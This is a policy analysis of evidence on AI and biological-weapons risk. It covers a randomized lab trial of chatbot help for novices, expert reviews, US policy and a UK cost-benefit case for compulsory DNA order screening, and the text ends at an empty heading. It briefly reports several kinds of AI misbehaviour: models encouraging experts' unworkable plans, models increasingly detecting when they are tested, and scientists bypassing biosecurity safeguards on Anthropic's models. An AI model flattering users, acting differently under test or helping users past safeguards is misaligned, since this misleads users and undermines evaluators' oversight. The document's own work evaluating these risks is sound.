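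The two studies addressed different questions and tested different generations of models, so this is not a reversal of RAND's 2024 result. Mouton and colleagues compared groups of people with and without a chatbot. Brent and McKelvey, two scientists able to recognise a correct answer, judged the quality of the guidance. Neither their evidence nor the box of test tubes taken to the White House in 2023 shows how much a chatbot would help a beginner.

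### The trial in Massachusetts

Active Site, a research non-profit, tested how LLM assistance affected beginners' performance in hands-on biology work between 26 June and 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. The study had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had been short or had involved ten people at most.

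The team split them at random into a group of 77, who could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a group of 76, who had the internet with AI tools blocked. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally stop dangerous requests, were off, so the trial measured what the models could offer without that filtering. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the split and then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

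Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out the method themselves and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

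The team's main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people did so with AI and five without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
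| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. The AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, its success rate was significantly higher, at 80% against 63%. This result is suggestive, but the team tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. AI users also tended to get further through each task before they stopped, which a count of finished tasks does not show.

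The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a beginner might want to show someone a photograph of an ailing cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI lost confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

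### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the internet group, so chance had a large part in the result. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. Hong and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for that ratio, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. AI might therefore have cut a beginner's chances of finishing by about three quarters or multiplied them by about two and a half.

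Because the internet group had five completions, the AI group would have needed thirteen, a rate of 17%, for the difference to be statistically significant by the trial's own test. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

The trial rules out more when the effect is measured in percentage points. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 points lower, with a confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. AI therefore probably did not raise the completion rate by more than about seven points. The researchers had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Those gains, of about 22 and 15 points, are well outside the interval.

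Both predictions also imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and a doubling is inside the interval for the ratio. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, with or without AI, but the trial cannot show that they were wrong about how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances. That multiplier may be what matters for rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people each had a 0.1% chance of making a weapon. Doubling that chance would barely change the average person's prospects, but it would raise the expected number of successes from one to two.

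The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses much more information than nine completions provide, but the researchers chose the analysis after the fact, and it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. Active Site's summary gives a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 times for the average novice. That range also comes from the combined model, and readers could easily mistake it for the direct comparison, which is much less certain.

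Multiplying the chances of separate steps can underestimate an attacker's overall chance of success. Multiplying the completion rates for the three core tasks gives about 2% for the AI group and 1% for the internet group, but the actual rates of completing all three were 5.2% and 6.6%. Treating the tasks as independent would therefore have underestimated these beginners by a factor of almost three in the AI group and more than five in the internet group. One reason is that nobody could start producing the virus before growing cells successfully. Another is probably that the same able people did well on all the tasks.

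### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the result as proof that tacit knowledge protects against AI-assisted attacks, since a chatbot cannot teach manual skill. Others thought the 2025 models weren't good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND tried to settle this by reviewing the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, focused on the DNA task, which 12 of the 77 AI users completed.

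Based on the original records, the hands-on work appeared to be the obstacle, because 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had requested the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had also requested wrong pieces of DNA and then used those instead. Only 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the earlier count of 56.

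The models often gave wrong advice on choosing the DNA, even though this step is purely computational and a chatbot ought to be most useful there. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, said in the same article that someone who needs a model's help cannot tell when the help is bad.

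The 41% figure is the most favourable reading. People who chose the right materials may also have had better manual skills, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. Seventeen people had the right DNA and method and still failed. SecureBio also built the virology test whose relevance the trial had called into question, so it has some interest in blaming the models rather than the gap between tests and laboratory work. But the count is based on what participants wrote in their notebooks, and it weakens the claim that manual skill was the only barrier.

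Which explanation is right matters to governments. If beginners fail because they are clumsy, better chatbots will change little until robots do the handling for them. But every improvement in the models will make beginners more likely to succeed if the cause is bad advice.

### From 2025 models to those of late 2026

The models used in the trial are now well over a year old. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to an article by one of its co-authors for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly written questions. They suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift.

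That is plausible, particularly for the DNA task, but it is an inference from what models can answer to what people will do. The forecasters who made the same kind of inference in 2025 expected a 15-point gain that did not appear.

Results from more recent tests are mixed. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which major AI companies use, tested AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software and found that the leading ones match or exceed human experts. In the same study, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully. Such a robot does some of the handling that beginners find hard, but the user needs access to one. Beam's developers reported a score of 61% on another SecureBio test, which covers human pathogens. SecureBio says a score of 31% on that test is above the median expert's.

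AI agents do worse when they must decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects, up to the point of a decision, and asked for the next step. The two best, from OpenAI and Anthropic, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. A beginner, unlike an expert, probably could not supply that hint. The marking was strict because it followed the laboratory's actual decision, even though another experiment might also have been reasonable.

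Developers have seen the same problem. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. It explained in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that tests built from published charts may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that are part of everyday work.

Anthropic has tested its models with PhD biologists. Hindustan Times reports that biologists using the models Mythos and Opus worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. But every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. When experts proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged it. One evaluator of an attack plan wrote that Mythos had suggested steps that "would actually guarantee failure".

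These tests with experts took place on paper, and no public trial has compared experts with and without AI in a laboratory. This gap is serious because most of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people than about beginners. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might gain more from AI. According to METR's article, such trials are rare because experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Using real pathogens would be harder still, since making parts of a biological weapon to measure uplift would probably break the Biological Weapons Convention.

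Active Site planned to publish a second trial before the end of 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The first trial remains good evidence of what beginners could do in eight weeks with the chatbots of mid-2025. It should not reassure officials about current models, and the newer test scores are not a substitute for it.

### How the evidence reached policymakers

Policy bodies have had to combine these results, with varying success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares the Active Site trial with the Scale AI study and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is a sensible reading. But Scale AI's figure of 4.16 measures accuracy on hard questions, while the trial measured finished laboratory work, so the difference between the numbers does not show how much of the benefit is lost in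 the laboratory. The two studies also used different participants and tasks. The same review accepts Brent and McKelvey's conclusion that models can guide a user to a live virus, without distinguishing between whether the guidance is good and whether a user can succeed with it.

In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a summary of its June 2025 roundtable, where several participants had emphasised the risk of malicious beginners using chatbots. They met before Active Site had any results from its trial, and those results complicated this view a few weeks after the summary came out.

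Accounts of the trial have both understated and overstated its results. A headline of "no uplift" understates them because it omits the wide uncertainty interval and the AI group's progress through the steps. Hindustan Times overstated them when it wrote that some novices "were able to synthesise a virus". Those novices had completed separate, simplified tasks with a harmless virus, and the researchers had supplied some of the genetic material.

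The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* offers a more useful way to connect an experiment to policy, which is to ask forecasters in advance what a future result would mean. Its forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. That number is a guess, but officials can compare the next result with it. The forecasters' estimates of the risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, though some of that agreement may come from copying.

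METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, between METR's estimates for two well-known written tests, but took four people more than a year. The article also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

AI companies have used this research more visibly than governments have. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. According to Hindustan Times, the virology scores influenced such decisions. The companies remain unsure what the scores mean. Anthropic wrote that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift.

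Less is documented about how governments have used these results. RAND's 2024 report came out three months after Biden's order, so its final result cannot have shaped the order. The AI Security Institute is part of the UK government, so its findings show that officials now measure these abilities themselves, but not that an outside group persuaded them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published, drew on tests in which models outperform experts at virology and laboratory troubleshooting. This is a documented use of such evidence in a report that informs governments, but not in a government decision.

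The public evidence shows only that the Active Site trial had contact with government. Its advisory board included government experts and one representative from each of two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues cite the international report and the White House's AI Action Plan to show that governments care about the question, but both documents came out before the trial was published and could not have used its result. METR's article, written by one of the trial's senior authors, claims that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk, but it names no official who changed a policy.

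## Scientific assessments commissioned by governments

When experiments give conflicting results, officials can ask scientists to review them all and report what is known. Governments have asked for two such reviews that cover AI and biological risk. The US Department of Defense sponsored the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in March 2025. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues.

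The American committee concluded that no biological AI tool could design a new virus. According to the international report, several AI companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The two findings do not contradict each other, because they concern different technologies and rest on different standards of proof.

### A committee for the Pentagon

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the US government under an 1863 congressional charter. Biden's 2023 order required the Defense Department to commission the study from them. The department helped set its scope, and the Academies assembled a committee of twelve experts in AI, infectious disease and biosecurity. The co-chairs were Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and Lynda Stuart, a former head of the Institute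 for Protein Design at the University of Washington. Other members came from universities, government research facilities and companies, including Microsoft and Ginkgo Bioworks, but all served as individuals.

Officials from the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office briefed the committee in June 2024. According to the National Academies, the officials wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks. The committee read the published research and held three public meetings between August and October. Speakers included John Jumper and David Baker, who won Nobel Prizes that year for work on predicting and designing proteins. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who builds AI models of genomes, wrote a background paper on the technology. The committee saw no classified information, and its report is not a threat assessment.

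Nine outside experts then reviewed the draft in confidence, and two more scientists checked that the committee had considered their comments. The Academies call the result a consensus study, and it represents their institutional position, so an official can quote it without appearing to take one researcher's side. But the process also hides disagreement, because the comments stay private and reviewers don't endorse the conclusions or see the final text. Three months after publication, one of the nine reviewers, Greg McKelvey of RAND, and Brent posted their paper arguing that chatbots already increase the risk of biological weapons, a question outside the committee's remit.

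The committee made seven recommendations, six of them for more research, data or computing, and several of its members work for institutions that supply these. Their employment is relevant to the committee's requests for money, but it is no reason to doubt the technical findings.

### What the committee concluded about viruses

The committee considered three tasks of increasing difficulty. For the easiest, it found that existing tools could design or redesign toxins and that some of these toxins might get past DNA order screening, though the harm would probably stay local.

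Changing an existing virus to make it more dangerous is harder. The National Academies found that tools may predict a few specific features linked to virulence, but that poor data and the complexity of biology limit what they can do. The committee compared this with predicting protein structure, where the best-known AI model, AlphaFold, was trained on about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. For viruses, researchers have many genetic sequences but few measurements of what each one does. Even for the virus that causes Covid-19, they had measured the relevant traits for only a small fraction of the more than 15 million sequences on file.

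The committee found that no available tool could design a wholly new virus, and it knew of no dataset that could be used to train one. Its formal conclusion was narrower, stating that AI tools could not currently be used to design and then build a replicating, transmissible agent with epidemic or pandemic potential. Physical production was a separate obstacle, which better biological models would not remove but automated laboratories might reduce.

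The committee treated new datasets as an early warning because a model cannot learn from data that do not exist. It recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute adopt an "if-then" strategy, in which specific datasets or abilities trigger specific responses. For example, if researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the government should test whether models can predict or design virulence. If a model can "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate, the government should assess the weapons risk. The committee also wanted officials to watch for accurate predictions of how viruses spread, designs that need little laboratory testing, and better automated laboratories.

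*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, praises this as a pragmatic alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The approach does spare researchers from rules about capabilities that do not exist. However, the committee set no thresholds, and terms such as "clear" and "robust" leave plenty of room to argue that a condition has not been met. The committee also acknowledged that there is no way to determine how much data a model needs, which makes a numerical threshold hard to set.

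### AI-designed viruses, six months later

In September 2025, Hie, the committee's consultant, and his colleagues posted the study of AI-designed viruses that *Science* published in August 2026. The study, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025), used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to produce the sixteen working viruses, all of them phages, which infect only bacteria. According to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, combinations of these phages overcame two bacterial strains that had become resistant to similar natural viruses, a result that could be useful in medicine.

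The Academies' press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), included the committee's broadest statement, that no available tool could "design a novel virus". That is no longer true after the study by King and colleagues. The committee's formal conclusion about epidemic and pandemic agents still holds, because the viruses in the study cannot infect people. King and colleagues also used a natural virus as a template and needed experiments to find out which designs worked, and the committee had described designing a virus without a template or testing as a more advanced ability.

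The study's sixteen successes after laboratory testing may not meet the committee's condition, depending on how "predictably" is interpreted. They are still a good reason for a government to carry out the assessment.

A more serious problem with waiting for a trigger is that the government may discover an open model's dangerous ability after thousands of people have a copy. An if-then strategy suits a model that a company can withdraw or restrict, but Evo 2's developers had released it openly in February 2025, a month before the committee reported. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that controlling the use of such tools becomes harder once they are widely distributed. Evo 2 took about 2.25×10²⁴ computing operations to train, according to the Center for Health Security. That is more than twenty times the reporting threshold for biological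 models in Biden's order, which no longer applied when Evo 2 was released.

In a commentary published with the *Science* paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote that AI can now be used to compose viral genomes, but that the governance needed to steer this ability safely does not exist. They recommended leaving sensitive viral sequences out of training data. The committee had been warier of this measure because it could make models worse at tasks such as vaccine design. The National Academies also report that restrictions on AlphaFold 3 delayed researchers working on an mpox vaccine by several weeks. The phage study strengthens Inglesby and Hanke's case because it suggests that whole-genome design can work once a model has suitable data, but it does not address the committee's concern about vaccines.

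The committee's scope is also less clear-cut now that AI agents can begin to use biological tools. The committee left out general chatbots, though it considered their future use as assistants for biological software. In spring 2026 NTI described progress in biological tools as steady and incremental, but said that AI coding agents were lowering the barriers to computational biology. Someone who reads the committee's findings now could therefore judge the tools correctly but underestimate what a person can do with a chatbot operating them.

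### An international report without recommendations

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and over 100 experts contributed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel.

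The panel gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the text, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. The report is therefore a synthesis by independent experts rather than a position that 29 governments negotiated or approved. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works, provide the secretariat.

Policy units and companies also contributed to the report. Richard Moulange of CLTR was in the writing group, and CLTR, RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the organisations that reviewed the draft. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which built the virology test, reviewed it informally. The writers therefore had access to people who knew the experiments well, but some of the contributors had produced the evidence or had a commercial interest in how the report presented it.

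The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but its choice of subjects can still influence which risks ministers consider when they plan the year's work. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, with a section on biological and chemical risks, including biological weapons. It drops the previous edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

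The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Sections on individual risks end with the challenges for policymakers, and a long chapter describes possible safeguards. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, seems to have read the report as offering something close to advice. He wrote in a foreword that it "highlights practical approaches", among them capability thresholds and if-then commitments.

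Countries that would never agree on a law can accept a report of this kind. But readers may not notice how the choice of which risks to include and which remedies to describe has influenced them, whereas they can debate and reject an explicit recommendation.

### Why the biological findings differ

Bengio and colleagues' report covered biological tools as well as the companies' tests and the extra safeguards that followed them. Fattahi's (2026) summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the day after the report, highlights the finding that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. That figure applies only to high-performing tools and is not evidence that anyone has misused them.

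| | National Academies | International report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | February 2026 |
| Main subject | Biological AI tools, without general chatbots | General-purpose AI, including chatbots and agents |
| Main biological concern | New or modified agents that could cause an epidemic | Novices who get help with biological weapons |
| Central finding | No tool can design a new virus | Companies cannot rule out meaningful help |
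| What the finding rests on | Published evidence of what tools can do | Companies' tests before release, among other evidence |
| Recommendations | Seven | None |

The reports differ partly because the phage study and much stronger chatbots appeared in the eleven months between them. A difference in scope explains more, because the National Academies asked whether biological tools could create new kinds of danger, while the companies' tests are about chatbots that help novices.

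When evidence is thin, the two standards of proof also lead to opposite conclusions. The committee asked whether anyone had shown that a tool could do something, so a shortage of research looks reassuring, and the committee acknowledged a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of such tools. The companies asked whether they could rule out an ability, so a poor test looks alarming because it rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues add that testing has become less reliable because models more often detect when they are being tested. Neither the committee's finding nor the companies' gives the probability of an attack, so officials should not average them as if they were two estimates of the same thing.

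Later evidence has also complicated the international report. Active Site's laboratory trial, which appeared later the same month, found that chatbots did not measurably help beginners finish the work. The extra safeguards have also proved imperfect. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that working scientists had used its models in ways that bypassed biosecurity protections. Anthropic did not say that the scientists intended harm.

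### The committee's advice and the AI Action Plan

By the time the National Academies published their report, President Trump had revoked the order that required it, and the officials who had asked for it had left. In July 2025 the new administration issued *America's AI Action Plan*, which presents AI as a race for global dominance and has a short section on biosecurity. The Center for Health Security identifies three measures in that section, one of which gives a role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

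| Action Plan | National Academies | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded institutions must buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement | Called screening an imperfect control and wanted more research on it | Executive orders from 2023 and 2025; Center for Health Security; NTI |
| Suppliers and government develop a way to share data on suspicious customers | No such recommendation; suggested guidance on what information should accompany an order | Center for Health Security |
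| CAISI, security agencies and research institutions build and update tests of AI models | Continuous testing by the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, tied to if-then triggers | 2024 national security memorandum; Center for Health Security |

None of the three is good evidence that the committee influenced the plan. The White House went further on DNA screening than the committee did, and other groups had asked for screening more directly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) had urged the administration to keep the existing screening framework, and NTI had asked it to strengthen the framework.

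The third measure is closer to the committee's advice, but Biden had already given the AI Safety Institute similar work in a national security memorandum in October 2024, while the committee was still gathering evidence. The National Academies' report summarises that memorandum. None of the three measures resembles the committee's most distinctive idea, which was to monitor new datasets and decide the responses in advance.

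Other parts of the plan overlap somewhat with the committee's recommendations. The committee wanted the government to fund and standardise biological data for AI. The plan calls for minimum quality standards for such data and proposes exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. Both documents also include a role for a pilot scheme that shares computing and data with researchers. But the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had also urged the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource, so the match on data is weak evidence of the committee's influence too. The Center for Health Security's guide lists no counterpart to the committee's recommendations on disease surveillance, AI-designed medicines or an emergency partnership with industry.

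Officials who share one of the committee's concerns may have got it from someone else. For example, the committee had warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that screening would miss. The Congressional Research Service mentions the same concern but attributes it to NIST.

### Slow authority and quick advice

The National Academies' study appeared more than sixteen months after Biden's order and nine months after officials briefed the committee. It involved twelve committee members, ten staff, a consultant, and eleven people who reviewed the draft or oversaw its review. The international report took about a year from the start of planning and had a secretariat of fourteen. In 2023, CLTR had fewer staff than the Academies' committee had members.

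A think tank can work faster because it does not need a committee to agree, and it can choose its own scope. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers both chatbots and biological tools. It warns that chatbots are close to giving novices meaningful help, uses Evo 2 to illustrate where biological tools are heading, and calls current US defences "ill-equipped". Covering both makes the report more useful to an official who has to deal with the whole problem, but a sceptical colleague can dismiss it as one organisation's opinion more easily than they could dismiss the Academies' findings, even when those are out of date.

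The Center for Health Security sent its advice on the Action Plan in March 2025, the same month the Academies published their study. Two of its four recommendations, DNA screening and government tests of AI models for biological risks, appear in the plan. Whether or not the Center influenced the plan, short advice that answers a current request has an advantage over a long study whose sponsor has left office.

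Both assessments count as documented use because governments commissioned them. Governments have also circulated the international report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents it on an official website. In a release carried by PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the organisers said it would inform discussions at India's AI summit that month. There is much less evidence that either report changed a decision. The evidence that the National Academies report affected the Action Plan is a weak textual match. A Defense Department or CAISI document that set if-then triggers for biological data would be much better evidence that the committee had changed policy, but neither body is known to have published one. The public record does not connect the international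 report's biological findings to a particular government decision.

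## The UK: a think tank's case for compulsory DNA order screening

CLTR, the London think tank, has wanted the UK government to make DNA order screening compulsory since at least 2023. It made the case in a workshop for the science ministry, at a parliamentary hearing and in a cost-benefit analysis. A minister answered a written question about the analysis in February 2026. Five months later, the government said it aimed to decide within a year whether to give its voluntary screening guidance the force of law. It is easier to trace how CLTR's advice reached ministers than it is for the National Academies' study or the international report, but several other groups were pressing for similar changes.

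### A workshop and a hearing

In October 2023 CLTR ran a workshop on screening for DSIT, the science ministry, with people from universities, policy organisations and companies. Nelson and Rose set out the resulting recommendations as four steps for the government:

1. Write guidance that sets baseline standards for checking customers and sequences, and explains how to report a suspicious order.
2. Provide shared resources, such as databases for screening and for suspicious orders, so that suppliers carry less of the burden.
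3. Find out what works, using performance standards for screening tools, test sets and red-team exercises.
4. Make screening a legal requirement, with financial incentives to help suppliers comply.

The order of the steps matters because a legal duty to screen achieves little while suppliers disagree about which sequences are dangerous. A supplier with poor software could obey the law and still miss them. A ministry can also issue guidance without Parliament. But a staged plan lets a government take the first step, say that it is following expert advice, and stop there.

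In April 2024 Viscount Stansgate, a member of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, asked Sophie Rose of CLTR whether compulsory screening would help. Rose said it would, and that suppliers had told CLTR the same. Screening costs money, especially when a specialist has to work out what a customer has ordered, so a supplier that skips it has a competitive advantage. A legal duty would also make it easier for suppliers to ask customers awkward questions, because they could say the law required it.

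Piers Millett, the other witness, also supported compulsory screening but pointed out that few companies make DNA in the UK. Millett thought it might matter more to make researchers buy from suppliers that screen, perhaps as a condition of public funding, as in the US. Overseas suppliers were harder to deal with, since a British researcher can order from a country with no rules. Millett suggested requiring companies to show that they had used screened DNA before selling engineering biology products in the UK. Millett's organisation had an interest in wider screening, because it was about to launch a free screening tool.

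The White House had published its own screening framework the day before the hearing. Rose told the committee that the framework defined a sequence of concern, based on official lists of dangerous agents, and included a plan to broaden that definition by October 2026. British officials therefore had an American model to work from as well as CLTR's advice.

### The guidance of October 2024

DSIT published its guidance on 8 October 2024, three months after a change of government. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes it as similar to the American version. The guidance applies to everyone in the UK who orders or supplies synthetic genetic material, including resellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers. It asks customers to declare when an order contains a sequence of concern and explain why they need it. Suppliers should verify the customer's identity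 for every order, keep the information, and ask for an update every 18 months. For some organisms, they should also ask for proof that the customer may legally have the sequence.

DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* presents screening as a way to address deliberate and accidental misuse "whilst enabling and championing legitimate use". A supplier that ignores the guidance faces no penalty.

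The guidance, issued a year after the workshop, included much of what CLTR had proposed as a first step. This overlap is only weak evidence that CLTR influenced the guidance, because the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 had already committed ministers to look at screening again and the US had had its own guidance since 2010. The workshop is better evidence because DSIT heard CLTR's views on screening there before the policy was settled, although the account of the workshop comes from CLTR.

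### How the cost-benefit analysis works

In December 2025 CLTR published *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK*. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) report that CLTR's main result was that compulsory screening would produce about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. They say CLTR followed the standard government method for such analyses, and they use the figure to argue for a similar law in the US.

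That method compares a policy with what would happen without it. CLTR's policy was a legal duty to screen orders longer than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length, and the UK's existing arrangement is the voluntary guidance. RAND's parallel study, *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), compared voluntary guidance, a condition on research funding, and an EU-wide law. The funding condition is closest to what Millett had suggested to the Lords.

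The case for a law depends heavily on how much screening suppliers already do, because only the additional screening counts. If nearly every supplier already screens, a law costs little and may add little safety. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that a fifth of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Those orders may account for much more than a fifth of the danger, since an attacker would look for a supplier that does not screen.

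The benefits in CLTR's analysis come from making pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents less likely. To express such a benefit in money, an analyst multiplies estimates of the incident's probability in a given year, its cost to the country, and the share of such incidents the policy would prevent. The result is the expected saving for that year. The analyst then adds up the savings across all kinds of incident and all years, giving less weight to later savings.

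The costs are easier to find out. Several screening tools are free, but suppliers need skilled staff to review flagged orders, and they have to check customers. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 to check that the customer is legitimate for each order above 200 base pairs. It also calls cost a major barrier to wider screening, which is surprising if the figure is under a pound. A likely explanation is that most orders raise no concern and cost almost nothing to check, while a few take a specialist hours. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest cost was not knowing how much screening was good enough. A clear legal standard might therefore reduce some costs as well as add others.

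For a single kind of incident, the whole calculation comes down to one line:

benefit per £1 = (yearly chance of an attack × share prevented × loss) ÷ yearly cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that compulsory screening costs £10 million a year, that an attack with ordered DNA would cost the UK £100 billion, and that screening would prevent a quarter of such attacks. For the law to return £3.50 for every £1 spent, the yearly chance of an attack without it would have to be 0.14%, or about 1 in 700, which gives an expected saving of £35 million a year. Almost all of that saving comes from an event that would probably not happen in a lifetime.

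### How far the benefits could fall

With £3.50 of benefits for every £1 of costs, the policy would still break even if benefits were about 71% lower than estimated, or if costs were three and a half times as high. In the invented example, it would break even if the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 700.

The table shows how the ratio would change if the assumptions were wrong. It starts from CLTR's result and treats the benefits as coming from a single kind of incident, so an error affecting only toxin releases, for example, would change the ratio less than the table suggests.

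| Change in the assumptions | Benefit per £1 |
|---|---|
| None | £3.50 |
| Costs are double the estimate | £1.75 |
| An attack is half as likely | £1.75 |
| An attack is half as likely and screening prevents half as many | £0.88 |
| An attack is ten times less likely | £0.35 |
| An attack is ten times more likely | £35 |

Every factor has the same proportional effect, so the assumption that matters most is the one that could be furthest wrong. Analysts can ask suppliers about their costs, base the loss from a pandemic on Covid-19, and test screening with red-team exercises. But they have no comparable way to measure how often someone will try to cause a pandemic with ordered DNA, and two estimates that differ tenfold could both be reasonable.

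Some of the evidence people use for this number is about ability. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate by Kevin Esvelt, the genetic engineer who packed the White House test tubes, that about 30,000 people have the skills to assemble a pandemic virus from scratch. But the risk also depends on how many of them would want to do it.

AI could make screening more or less valuable. If chatbots help more people use the DNA they order, an attack becomes more likely and each pound spent on screening is worth more. If AI also helps people disguise what they are ordering, screening prevents a smaller share of attacks and is worth less. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) acknowledge this second problem, writing that many current screening methods may be inadequate without further changes. They are optimistic about better methods but accept that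 screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they say they would give it lower priority. Their admission carries some weight because they work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that has championed screening for years.

An analysis from December 2025 could easily be out of date on both points. A government relying on it in 2027 would need to check whether screening still prevents the same share of attacks. The red-team exercises in CLTR's third step were meant to check this.

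### Putting a price on something that has never happened

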